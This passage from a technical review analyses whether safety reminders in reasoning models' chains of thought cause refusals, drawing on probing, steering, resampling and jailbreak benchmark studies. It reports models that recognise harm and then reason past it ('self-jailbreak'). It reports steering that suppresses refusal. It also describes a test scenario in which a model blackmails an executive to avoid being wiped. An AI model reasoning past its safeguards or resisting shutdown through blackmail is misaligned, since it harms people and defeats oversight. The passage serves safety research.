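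These comparisons are good evidence that thinking does not make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but much weaker evidence that it has no effect. If a longer trace makes a model more compliant, something in the trace is changing its decisions, even if often for the worse. Jeung and colleagues found that a 7B DeepSeek model gave far fewer harmful answers when they skipped its thinking.

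### Testing changes of stance

The most direct evidence about reminders comes from Ri and colleagues, who looked for single passages where a trace shifts between leaning towards compliance and leaning towards refusal, and measured whether the shift changed the answer.

1. Three language models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) label each sentence of the trace as leaning towards compliance, leaning towards refusal, or neutral. The majority label counts.
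2. Wherever the labels swing from one side to the other, the researchers mark a change of stance.
3. They cut the trace just before the change and sample 100 final answers, then do the same just after it.
4. If the share of refusals differs significantly between the two samples, they call the change meaningful. Otherwise, they call it performative.

They also record whether the prefix before the change was locked, so that the sampled answers already fell on one side.

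In a hypothetical trace, a model is asked how pickpockets work, for a magician's stage act. It plans a friendly answer and then writes, "Wait, this could help a real thief." If 97 of 100 answers sampled just before that sentence comply, and 95 of 100 sampled just after it do, the prefix was locked and the change was performative. If the counts are instead 60 and 30, the prefix was open and the change was meaningful.

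Only 15–34% of traces contained any change of stance. The table gives averages per trace, and the share in the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Changes of stance per trace | Significant changes per trace | Share significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

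Depending on the model, 71–92% of the changes had no significant effect on the answer. About 74% of them occurred in locked prefixes. The reasoning trace reads as if the model is weighing the request, but the model would have given the same answer before and after the change.

Few of the changes are significant, but between 87% and 98% of those moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, as the steering view predicts. Passages that leaned towards refusal, for example, usually led to more refusals. Statistical flukes would move the answers in the wrong direction about half the time. At most 13% of the significant changes did, so flukes can make up no more than about a quarter of them.

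The changes are also concentrated in a minority of traces. Olmo-3-7B-Think averaged 1.43 changes per trace, but at most about a third of traces contained any, so those traces must have averaged at least four. A trace with five changes, only one of which mattered, adds four performative changes and one meaningful one to the total. The share of traces with changes in which at least one mattered could therefore be quite a bit higher than the share of changes that mattered.

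### What defences do to these changes

Ri and colleagues repeated the test with three defences that intervene while the model is thinking. The first two were SafeRemind, from Kim and colleagues, and the untrained version of SAFEPATH's opening phrase. The third, progressive self-reflection, stops every 32 tokens to ask the model whether the text so far is harmful, and discards the latest stretch if the model answers yes.

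Their version of SafeRemind differs from the original. It inserts the phrase "Wait, let me think again. Does this request involve potentially harmful content?" after a sudden drop in entropy, up to three times per trace. This phrase is a real reminder, without the list of 14 prohibited categories or the order to refuse.

With reminders, the numbers of total and significant changes of stance fell in 22 of 24 comparisons. If reminders made models deliberate more, one might expect more changes, or at least more significant ones. With SafeRemind, changes of stance dropped from 1.43 to 0.30 per trace in Olmo-3-7B-Think and from 0.66 to 0.14 in Phi-4-Reasoning. Significant changes in Phi-4-Reasoning fell from 0.14 to 0.02. The numbers barely changed in Qwen3-8B. In GPT-OSS-20B, significant changes rose from 0.09 to 0.13 per trace with SafeRemind, although the total number fell.

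Ri and colleagues infer that the defences reduce harmful answers by suppressing what little deliberation there was, and they note that over-refusal usually rises at the same time. But the steering view also predicts fewer swings, because a trace is less likely to swing later if an early reminder has already turned it towards refusal. A count of later swings therefore cannot show whether the reminder caused the refusal.

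Defences that retrain the model had mixed effects. Training on the model's own traces kept the early signal intact and reduced both kinds of stance change. Training on traces from other sources lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.11 and reduced the total number of stance changes, but largely preserved the number of significant ones. So how early the outcome can be predicted depends at least partly on how the model was trained.

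### Early answers to ordinary questions

Researchers have found similar early commitments on questions unrelated to safety, where the pattern depends heavily on how hard the question is.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the full-size DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond asks graduate-level science questions that take several steps of reasoning. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer. They applied a probe to the model's hidden states, forced the model to answer immediately, and had a separate language model read the trace so far and report which answer, if any, the model being studied had settled on.

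On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, but the reader of the trace became accurate only later. The model often kept writing as if it were still working out an answer it already had. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the gap between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement, where zero means that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two gaps were closer, at 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the science questions.

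Boppana and colleagues also counted moments of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation in the traces, which are the nearest equivalent of a reminder on these questions. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1's traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in its other traces. The researchers take this as a sign that the moments reflect real uncertainty. That seems fair, but they write in their abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence, and a twofold difference is much weaker than that.

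If reminders worked the same way, they would appear mostly when the model was undecided. This still wouldn't establish whether the words cause the shift or follow it. Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order. In DeepSeek-R1 on the recall questions, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe's confidence as before it, while in GPT-OSS-120B they tended to come first. The results also changed substantially with the window size the researchers used.

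Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, placed their probe at the last token before the reasoning begins. They tested five instruction-tuned chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four sets of yes-or-no questions. These models write out their reasoning when prompted to. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helps most.

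They then replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed no more than 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations. This suggests that the models seldom needed the reasoning. Replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake had a much larger effect on some tasks. One task asked whether a sentence about history contained an anachronism. The probe was nearly perfect on this task, with an AUROC of at least 0.988 for every model, yet the faulty reasoning changed more than half of each model's answers.

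This result is the best reason to be careful with the Princeton probe. Even when an answer is almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning starts, changing the content of the reasoning can still overturn it. Cox and colleagues could also change many of the chat models' answers by pushing the hidden states along the direction their probe had found, so the early signal has some causal effect in those models. They had little success doing this with a reasoning model, although they could still decode its answers to some extent.

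It is unclear whether deciding to refuse is more like recalling a fact or working through a science problem. For a blatant request, it is probably like recall. A disguised request might take some working out, in which case the reasoning text would influence the decision more. The Princeton requests were hard, which makes the strong early signal more impressive, but they were hard in the sense that models often get them wrong, and a model can be wrong about a request even when it decides quickly and confidently.

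### What an early signal leaves open

A prompt can determine the outcome by triggering the reminder. Suppose a model almost always writes "Wait, is this harmful?" when given a blatantly harmful request, and that question makes it refuse. A probe at the first token would predict the refusal very well because the prompt makes the question nearly certain, but removing the question would still change the answer.

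Low continuation variance has the same weakness. Suppose 95 of 100 continuations from a prefix end in refusal. If half of the continuations contain a reminder, the reminder can't make much difference. It can raise the refusal rate by at most 10 points, with refusals in all 50 continuations that contain it and 45 of the 50 that don't. But if 95 of the 100 contain a reminder, those 95 might all end in refusal and the other 5 might all end in compliance. The answer could then depend entirely on the reminder even though the prefix is locked, because the prefix makes both the reminder and the refusal very likely.

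The probe also cannot distinguish between traces that follow the same prompt and begin with the same word, because the hidden state at that word is identical in both. When one such trace ends in refusal and another in compliance, something later in the text must cause the difference.

A reminder could easily come within the first 20% of a trace. In a trace of 500 words, the first fifth is 100 words, which is enough for five or six sentences, including at least one reminder. Ghosal and colleagues got most of the benefit of their defence from the first three steps. If the outcome seldom changes after the first fifth, that therefore fits the steering view quite well, provided that the reminders come early. It counts against the steering view only if the reminders come late, or if the outcome was just as fixed before the model had written anything.

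A single word at the start of the trace can greatly reduce how often a model complies with harmful requests. *First Token Matters* made two DeepSeek-R1 models begin their traces with one safety-related token, such as "Safety". On a set of plainly harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model. The prompts were unchanged, so what the models had computed by the end of the prompt did not fix the outcome. Ri and colleagues could accept this, because their probe predicts what a model will do without intervention, and these models hardly ever begin a trace with "Safety" on their own. The early leaning exists but is fairly easy to overturn, at least in small models on plainly harmful requests.

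The early signal may also not be a decision, because a model may register that a request is worrying before it forms a refusal. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined verbal "thoughts" from a medical model, both while it read a request and while it wrote its answer. Of 14 unsafe requests that the model refused, 11 prompted a safety concern while the model was still reading, compared with none of 20 harmless requests. Signs of a refusal were present for only 5 of the 14 at that stage, but for all 14 once the model was writing. The same safety concerns appeared in 6 other cases, but no refusal formed and the model complied with the request.

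The sample is tiny, and the medical requests were openly unsafe. But if the pattern holds more widely, recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate events, and the decision may happen while the model writes. The Princeton probe separated refusals from compliance well, so it probably measures more than recognition of harm. It could still be measuring how strongly the model registers the danger, with the model turning that into a refusal only as it writes the trace.

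### What "no significant effect" can hide

The test of stance changes avoids most of these problems, because it compares answers before and after a particular passage. Its main limit is sample size. With 100 answers on each side and a refusal rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07

At the usual 5% level, a difference must be at least 1.96 times the standard error of 0.07, or about 14 percentage points, to count as significant. A true change must be about (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.07, or 20 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected. If a passage raised the refusal rate from 45% to 55%, a worthwhile effect for a safeguard, the effect would go undetected about seven times in ten, and the passage would then be classed as performative.

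The problem is much smaller in locked prefixes. If all 100 answers before the change are compliant, 6 refusals out of 100 afterwards are enough for statistical significance. The finding that most changes in locked prefixes have little immediate effect is therefore fairly solid, and changes in locked prefixes make up about three quarters of all changes.

In the remaining quarter, the changes could often matter. In GPT-OSS-20B, 28% of all changes were significant, about the same as the share that occurred in open prefixes. If the significant changes were concentrated there, nearly every change that could have affected the answer did. In Qwen3-8B, only 8% of all changes were significant, so at most about a third of those in open prefixes can have been. The four models may differ more on this point than the headline range suggests.

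Labelling errors would also make changes of stance look performative, since a change that didn't happen can't have an effect. In a check of 436 traces, the three labelling models all agreed on 64.4% of the sentences and all disagreed on only 1.3%. That is decent agreement for a vague task, but a fair number of the labelled changes could still be false.

The test also covers more than reminders. Its instructions give the same label to a sentence that raises a safety concern and to one that treats the request as disallowed, so the test doesn't distinguish a reminder from a conclusion. It includes a reminder only if the reminder coincides with a swing, which excludes any reminder in a trace already leaning towards refusal. Because the test measures only the direct effect, a reminder that works through the text that follows it would also look performative.

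Ri and colleagues write that later thinking often has limited influence, not that it has none. They describe the passages that do change the answer as "rare but present" and suggest that future training could reward them. They acknowledge that they tested only open-weight models of moderate size, and that much larger models might behave differently. They also acknowledge that they looked only at refusal and compliance, not at deception, privacy or longer conversations. They don't know at what stage of training the early signal arises.

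## The view that the trace and the hidden states carry refusal together

Even if the hidden states contain an early signal, the text that follows could still affect whether the model refuses. Yang and colleagues argue that refusal depends on both the hidden states and the trace. They tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which Kim and colleagues also used. They changed the hidden states and the trace separately, and counted how many refusals each change overturned.

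### The refusal direction

A model's hidden state, also called its activations, is a list of thousands of numbers at each layer of the network. Such a list can be pictured as a point in space. Requests that the model refuses tend to land in a different region from requests that it answers, and the refusal direction is an arrow from the answered requests to the refused ones:

Refusal direction = average activations on refused harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

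Suppose the list had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on refused requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The refusal direction would be (4, 0), because only the first average differs between the two groups. Researchers steer the model by adding this direction to its activations as it runs, which makes refusal more likely, or subtracting it, which makes compliance more likely. In chat models without a trace, steering along this single direction can switch refusal on or off fairly reliably.

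Yang and colleagues calculated the direction from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones. These groups differ in both the harmfulness of the requests and the model's response, so the direction probably reflects both. Subtracting it may cause the model to process a harmful request as if it were harmless, which would make it less likely to write a reminder.

### Steering with and without the trace

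Steering can change the answer directly, while the model is writing it, or indirectly, by changing the trace that the model reads before it answers. A mediation design is an experiment that separates these two routes. Yang and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, all of which the model refused without steering. The table shows the percentage of these requests that the model complied with in each condition.

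| Trace before the answer | No steering | Steering against refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 0% | 39% |
| Trace rewritten under steering | 48% | 94% |
| No trace | Not reported | 70% |

When the researchers kept the original trace, steering could only act directly, and it overturned 39% of the refusals at the best layer they tried. This rose to 43% when they calculated the direction from activations at the end of the trace instead of the end of the request.

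To measure the indirect route, they had the model write traces under steering, then switched the steering off and let it answer from those traces. The model complied with 48% of the requests, so changing the trace alone overturned almost half of the refusals. With both these traces and steering, compliance reached 94%, about what steering achieves in chat models.

Rewriting the trace adds 48 percentage points without steering and 55 points with it. Steering adds 39 points with the original trace and 46 points with the rewritten one. With only 100 requests, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so these results don't show that either route matters more.

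The figures also show that either the original trace or the unsteered hidden states could sustain some refusals alone. With greedy decoding, each request has only one answer per condition. Applied separately, the two interventions changed 39 and 48 answers to compliance, which covers at most 87 requests, but applying both together changed 94. At least 7 requests therefore needed both. If the 39 and the 48 overlapped as much as chance predicts, the number would be about 26. Scoring errors could explain 7 such cases, but 26 would be harder to explain that way.

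The trace and the hidden states are not fully separate, because a model can use its trace only by reading it, which produces new hidden states. With the rewritten trace and no steering, the model still refused 52 requests. Those refusals need not come from a decision that the model stored before the trace began. The model was still reading the harmful request, and it may also have reacted to a harmful plan in the trace that it would not have written itself.

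### The missing condition

Yang and colleagues interpret the difference between 39% and 70% as evidence that the original trace reinforces refusal. Under steering, the original trace did prevent compliance with about 31 of the 100 requests. But they do not report what happens with no trace and no steering, so their results don't show whether the trace contributes to refusal in an unsteered model, which is the case that matters for spontaneous reminders.

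The missing figure would probably be low, since skipping the thinking made Jeung and colleagues' 7B model much safer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, also saw more refusals when they cut a model's thinking short. If the model would have refused nearly all 100 requests without a trace, the trace would have mattered for these requests only once steering had weakened the other signal.

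Yang and colleagues suggest a defence that suppresses the trace whenever the activations indicate refusal. This would leave the model with no trace and no steering, a condition they did not test, so their results cannot show whether the defence would work.

There is also a selection effect. All 100 original traces came before refusals, so it is not surprising that they supported refusal. Traces for requests that the model answers could easily have the opposite effect.

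### A baseline of 0%

Other groups have found the same 8B model much less safe than a compliance rate of 0% suggests. On JailbreakBench, Kim and colleagues found a refusal keyword in only 52% of its answers. One version of their guard labelled 33% of the answers unsafe, and a newer version 25%. Yin and colleagues report an attack success rate of 32.0% on the same benchmark. Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, found 45% of the answers unsafe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* reports 46% unsafe on 50 undisguised harmful requests from another test set.

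Random sampling can't explain why Yang and colleagues' results differ from those of Kim and colleagues, since both groups used greedy decoding. Yang and colleagues are also unlikely to have picked out the requests that the model refuses, because JailbreakBench contains only 100 harmful requests. Kim and colleagues ran the model with 4-bit weights, which may have made it less safe, but that would not explain why other groups found similar rates.

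The scoring is another possible cause. Yang and colleagues describe their measure as a safety score in one place, a refusal score in another and the output of a guard classifier in a third. The 0% is hard to explain under any of these descriptions. A phrase search would have missed many refusals, and in their own check the guard mislabelled 16% of refusals as compliance. At that rate, the guard should have mislabelled some of 100 genuine refusals.

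The published descriptions do not give enough detail to determine the cause, though prompt formatting is one possibility. Yang and colleagues have released their code, so another group could rerun the baseline.

Their comparisons still hold if they used the same settings and scoring in every condition. But if the true baseline compliance were about a third, as other groups' results suggest, 39% compliance with the original trace would mean steering had almost no direct effect.

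The published examples make the baseline more puzzling. In one case where steering overturned a refusal, the model had used its original trace to plan a break-in to a company's network almost from start to finish, mentioning the law only as one more consideration. The baseline still records a refusal after that trace. In another case, the steered answer counts as compliance although it ends by recommending that the user study defence instead. Some original traces therefore offered little support for refusal, and steering only partly overturned some refusals.

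### What the rewritten traces leave out

Yang and colleagues noticed that ethical reasons are prominent in unsteered traces but absent from steered ones. When asked for a defamatory article about a US president, for example, the unsteered model began its trace by considering the ethics and decided to refuse politely. With steering, it went straight to choosing a president and planning the headline.

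The missing ethical sentences may have caused the compliance, but the researchers did not check whether the pattern holds in all the traces or test removing only those sentences. A rewritten trace also adds a worked-out plan for the harmful answer, so the 48-point effect could come from the missing concern, the added plan or both. The effect shows that the trace as a whole matters, but it is not an estimate of what reminders do.

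### Refusal signals that drop just before the answer

Yin and colleagues studied how the refusal signal changes within a trace. They trained a probe on 256 examples of refusals and ordinary answers, and it classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly. The probe gives each point in a trace a refusal score, which estimates the probability that the model will refuse.

In models with poor safety results, the score rose gradually as the model reasoned, then levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, around the end-of-thinking marker. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, including versions of Phi and Qwen3, showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose at the end.

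Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the last moment, but the probe may not support such a specific reading. They trained it on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers from harmless conversations, so a high score in the middle of a trace could mean only that the topic is dangerous. They also used only the last token of each example, so the probe's scores elsewhere in the trace are less certain.

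There is causal evidence that something suppresses refusal, though. Yin and colleagues switched off the attention heads, which bring information from earlier text to the current position, that lowered the refusal score most. With 3% of the heads off, harmful answers fell below 10%. Switching off heads can also change what a model writes in its trace, so the refusal score's drop at the end may not account for the whole improvement.

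The cliff is compatible with the finding by Ri and colleagues that refusals and compliant cases become harder to tell apart in the middle of a trace and easier again near the answer. If a model detects the danger in nearly all harmful requests, the refusal score will be high in the middle of a trace whether or not the model goes on to comply. The two groups will separate only when the score falls in the compliant cases.

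If the signal can collapse after the last sentence of the trace, a harmful answer can follow a trace that contains a sincere-looking reminder and even a decision to refuse. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* lists this contradiction among its risky patterns and calls it reasoning-answer inconsistency.

### Models that reason their way past a concern

A model can also recognise that a request is harmful and then override that judgement later in the trace, which *When Models Outthink Their Safety* calls self-jailbreak. For example, if a user asks how to get into a locked garden shed, the model might note that this could be a burglary, decide that the user has probably lost the key, and give instructions.

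The researchers ran several models on 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak, a set that includes many disguised ones. A guard model labelled the final answers, and a second language model judged whether the early part of each trace explicitly identified the risk. Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed, and for 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1.

They sorted these cases by how the model got past its concern. In each of five models, 57% to 59% of the cases involved the assumption that a disclaimer would make a harmful answer acceptable. In another 37% to 41%, the model decided that the user's purpose was innocent, as in the shed example. The remaining 2% to 5% involved faulty logic, often on prompts with complicated or contradictory conditions.

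The 93.7% figure is the share of R1's unsafe answers that followed recognition of harm, not the chance that recognition leads to an unsafe answer. Recognition would have no association with the outcome if R1 also recognised the harm in about 94% of the requests it answered safely, and it could still be protective if R1 did so in nearly all of them. The figure does show that noticing harm often fails to prevent a harmful answer.

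A later check can sometimes keep faulty reasoning from leading to an unsafe answer. In one of the paper's two training methods, the researchers kept the faulty reasoning, added a self-check aimed at its particular excuse, and trained the model on the check and the safe answer. Unsafe answers from Qwen3-32B on WildJailbreak fell from 35.2% to 8.8%. The training changed the model's weights, so the check may not account for the whole drop.

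*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the same behaviour in several open-weight models after they were trained on harmless subjects such as mathematics and programming. It attributes the problem to two internal changes, a greater tendency to comply and a weaker perception of harm. This fits the view that refusal depends on the trace and the hidden states together, since a trace that explains away a concern may also weaken the internal signal that prompted the concern.

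### Unsafe traces that end in safe answers

The opposite mismatch is common too. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,000 traces and answers from four models, and labelled 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers unsafe. It is hard to tell from these similar totals how often a trace and its answer agree, because mismatches in opposite directions cancel out. Two of the models had their refusal behaviour deliberately suppressed, so the rates do not describe ordinary models.

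Yun and colleagues report the combinations directly for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on StrongReject. GPT-4o labelled the traces and the answers separately.

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trace | 21.4% | 1.3% |
| Unsafe trace | 25.2% | 52.1% |

About a third of the unsafe traces ended in a safe answer, and more than half of the safe answers followed an unsafe trace. On JailbreakBench, 15.0% of all responses had an unsafe trace and a safe answer. Some of these mismatches are probably labelling errors, since GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on only 85% of traces and 90% of answers in a check of 100 responses. The model's unsafe answers nearly always followed unsafe traces.

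An unsafe trace can still contain a reminder. In one example from Yang and colleagues, with no steering, a user asks how to hack an official's email account. The model writes at the start that this is illegal and that it shouldn't do it, but surveys possible methods anyway. Near the end it writes, "Wait, but all of this is illegal and unethical", then turns back towards refusal and refuses in its answer. A classifier would probably label the trace unsafe because of the methods in the middle.

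### Whether a reminder is sufficient or necessary

A reminder is not enough to make a model refuse. In the self-jailbreak cases, the model identified the request as risky, which goes further than a reminder, and still gave a harmful answer.

A reminder is not always necessary either, because models can refuse with no trace at all. The 52 refusals that remained after the trace was rewritten also support this, if the rewritten traces did omit ethical concerns. Unsafe traces followed by safe answers are weaker evidence, because some of them contain a reminder that may have caused the refusal.

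A reminder could still make refusal more likely without being sufficient or necessary for it. If the trace and the hidden states both influence refusal, the reminder's effect should depend on how likely the hidden states already make refusal. It would add little on a blatantly harmful request that the model is about to refuse anyway, and it might fail on a request that the model is already very likely to answer. The effect should be largest between these extremes, where the other signals are too weak to determine whether the model refuses.

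## Whether inserting or deleting a phrase shows what a spontaneous one does

If a reminder's effect depends on how likely the model already is to refuse, it will vary from point to point in a trace. To measure the effect at a given point, researchers have to change the text there and compare the answers. The oldest method, editing the reasoning by hand, predates reasoning models.

### Editing a trace by hand

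In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a 175-billion-parameter chat model's reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model reasoned step by step only because it was prompted to, and it wrote about four sentences per question.

In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model already gives the answer it would have given at the end, the remaining sentences probably make no difference. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

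In another test, a language model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the chat model continued from there. One question gave the share of people who own a television and the share of those owners who have at least four. The edit changed the second figure from 24% to 20%. The chat model used the wrong number, got 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

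Adding a mistake to the reasoning changed the answers more than cutting the reasoning short did, on all eight sets. This may be because the model keeps reasoning after an added mistake, so that test captures the total effect of the edit, while a model whose reasoning is cut short answers immediately, which captures only the direct effect. But an added mistake also introduces false information, so the two tests differ in more than whether the reasoning continues.

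Researchers still insert or delete a sentence by hand and see whether the answer changes, even though modern traces often have more than a hundred sentences. This method has two faults when used to study reminders.

First, the model may not use text it would not have written. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They inserted text such as a wrong calculation, an invented fact or a paragraph from an unrelated encyclopedia article at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through the trace, and sampled eight continuations each time. The models nearly always returned to the correct answer, though less reliably when the edit came early or the model was small.

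The models did not skip over the inserted text, since some edits more than tripled the length of the trace. The researchers kept only problems that every model had solved, which favoured recovery, because a model that can easily work out the answer again has little need to depend on one odd paragraph. Still, the results show why an inserted reminder that changes nothing is only weak evidence that spontaneous reminders have no effect, because the model may have recovered from the reminder just as it recovers from a stray paragraph.

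The same experiments offer weak evidence that doubts matter when the model writes them itself. Phrases like "wait" and "let me check" helped models recover from disruptive edits. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the trace, many of these phrases disappeared and accuracy fell. This is close to deleting all of a trace's doubts, but paraphrasing also changed the style of everything else, and none of these tests involved refusal.

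The second fault, which affects deletion, is that models often restate a deleted idea. Deleting a reminder can therefore seem to have no effect on refusal even if the restated reminder caused the model to refuse.

### Letting chance choose the next sentence

Resampling avoids the first fault because the model writes all the text itself. Suppose a user asks how to open a flatmate's letter without leaving any sign. In its trace, the model has restated the request and noted that steam softens glue. The experimenter fixes that prefix and samples 200 continuations. Of these, 40 begin with a reminder, such as "Wait, is it okay to read someone else's post?", and the other 160 do not.

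| First sentence after the prefix | Continuations | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Any other sentence | 160 | 64 | 40% |

The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 50. The trace continues to its natural end in both groups, so this estimates the total effect.

All 200 continuations start from the same prompt and the same hidden states, so neither the prompt nor an early tendency towards refusal in those states can explain the difference. Only the random sampling of the next tokens determines which continuations open with a reminder, much as a coin toss assigns patients to a drug or a placebo.

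If an experimenter copies one of the 40 reminders word for word and inserts it after the same prefix, the model calculates the same next-token probabilities as if it had written the reminder itself. An inserted reminder can therefore show what a spontaneous one does, if the model could plausibly have written that sentence at that point. A handwritten reminder fails this condition if the model would be unlikely to use its wording or put it in that position.

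Macar and colleagues found that a sentence can correlate strongly with a model's decision but have little effect on it. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and resampled its traces from each sentence to measure that sentence's effect. When a trace included "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence's causal effect was minuscule because the earlier text had already determined the answer. A sentence pointing out that the question was only whether to interview the candidate had a larger effect, raising the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points on one résumé.

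That was the largest effect they listed for any kind of sentence across eight résumés. If reminders have effects of similar size, a test with 100 answers on each side of a sentence will usually miss them. Macar and colleagues could detect effects this small because they grouped sentences with similar meanings across 500 traces per prompt and averaged over each group.

### What the difference leaves out

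The 35 points in the example are the effect of writing a reminder instead of whatever else the model might have written. Unlike the alternatives, reminders interrupt a plan, are questions, mention harm, and often begin with "Wait". Any of these differences could cause the refusals.

Suppose 60 of the 160 other continuations open with a neutral question, such as "Wait, is the envelope sealed with glue or tape?", and 36 of them end in refusal. The remaining 100 go straight on with the instructions, and 28 of them end in refusal. The reminder then raises the refusal rate by 47 percentage points compared with continuing the instructions, but by only 15 points compared with asking a neutral question. Both are valid effects, but only the 15-point difference comes close to measuring the effect of mentioning harm.

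Resampling also requires prefixes from which the model sometimes writes a reminder and sometimes doesn't. If the model always or never writes one, there is nothing to compare. If only 1 continuation in 100 opens with a reminder, collecting 40 reminders takes about 4,000 continuations. A defence like SafeRemind inserts its phrase at many points where this method can't measure the effect, which could be larger or smaller there.

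Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute even for common sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 continuations from each sentence of a trace. Their traces averaged 144 sentences, so this came to more than 14,000 continuations per trace on average.

### Sentences that appear whatever came before

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14B DeepSeek model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so that it could plausibly get each one right or wrong. They compared resampling with the older method of forcing an answer after each sentence.

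With forced answers, calculations seemed to matter most, but with resampling, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty had larger effects than calculations did. This is probably because a calculation supplies the answer but becomes almost inevitable once the model has made its plan.

In one trace, the model was asked how many binary digits a number has. Until its thirteenth sentence, it was likely to answer 20, which is wrong. That sentence was a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and it sharply raised the chance of the right answer, 19. Forcing an answer immediately after that sentence misses the effect, because the model has not yet done the calculation.

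A reminder is more like that decision than like a calculation, because it starts a check whose result comes later. The stance-change test by Ri and colleagues could miss such an effect because it also forces immediate answers.

*Thought Anchors* also includes a way to find out whether a later sentence depends on an earlier one:

Effect of S on a later sentence L = P(L appears after S) − P(L appears after a sentence unlike S)

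Suppose the model eventually writes "I should suggest talking to the flatmate instead" in 90% of continuations after the reminder, and in 88% after other sentences. The reminder raises the chance of that suggestion by only 2 percentage points. The suggestion may still determine the answer, but the model would usually have made it without the reminder.

Reminders can recur in the same way. If 100 of the 160 continuations without an initial reminder contain one a few lines later, the comparison is between continuations with an early reminder and a mixture of those with a late reminder and those with none. The 35-point difference could then greatly understate the effect of having no reminder at all. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully handle sentences with several sufficient causes, and that they did not formally study how models correct themselves.

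### Removing an idea until it stays away

Macar and colleagues developed a method for such cases and tested it on traces that end in blackmail. In their scenario, the model plays Alex, an assistant that handles email for a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that an executive plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. It can, for example, accept the shutdown, argue against it on professional grounds or threaten to expose the affair. The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

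They started with the measure of importance from *Thought Anchors*:

importance(S) = KL[answers when the next sentence is unlike S ‖ answers when it is S]

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For probabilities p and q, it is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the possible answers, and it is zero if the two sets are identical. In the example with the letter, the refusal rate is 40% without the reminder and 75% with it, so

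KL = 0.4 × log(0.4/0.75) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.25) ≈ 0.27

The condition "unlike S" matters because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again when it resamples. Without that condition, the comparison group would be all 200 continuations, including the 40 with reminders. The refusal rate across all 200 is 47%, so the reminder's apparent effect would shrink from 35 points to 28.

This measure has no sign, so a sentence that lowered the refusal rate from 40% to about 11% would also score 0.27. A plain difference in refusal rates is more useful for reminders, because it shows whether they raise or lower the rate. Macar and colleagues used this kind of difference for the yes-or-no interview decisions.

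Their stricter measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance, requires the idea to stay away for the rest of the trace:

importance++(S) = KL[answers when no later sentence resembles S ‖ answers when the next sentence is S]

To find such traces, they remove the idea repeatedly.

1. They resample the trace from the position of the target sentence.
2. They look for the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the target.
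3. If it is close enough, they count one round and resample again from that sentence.
4. They stop when nothing in the new text is close enough, or when they reach a maximum number of rounds.

The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. If the question about reading someone else's post comes back as "I should think about his privacy", then as "Opening this might be illegal", and then not at all, its resilience is 2.

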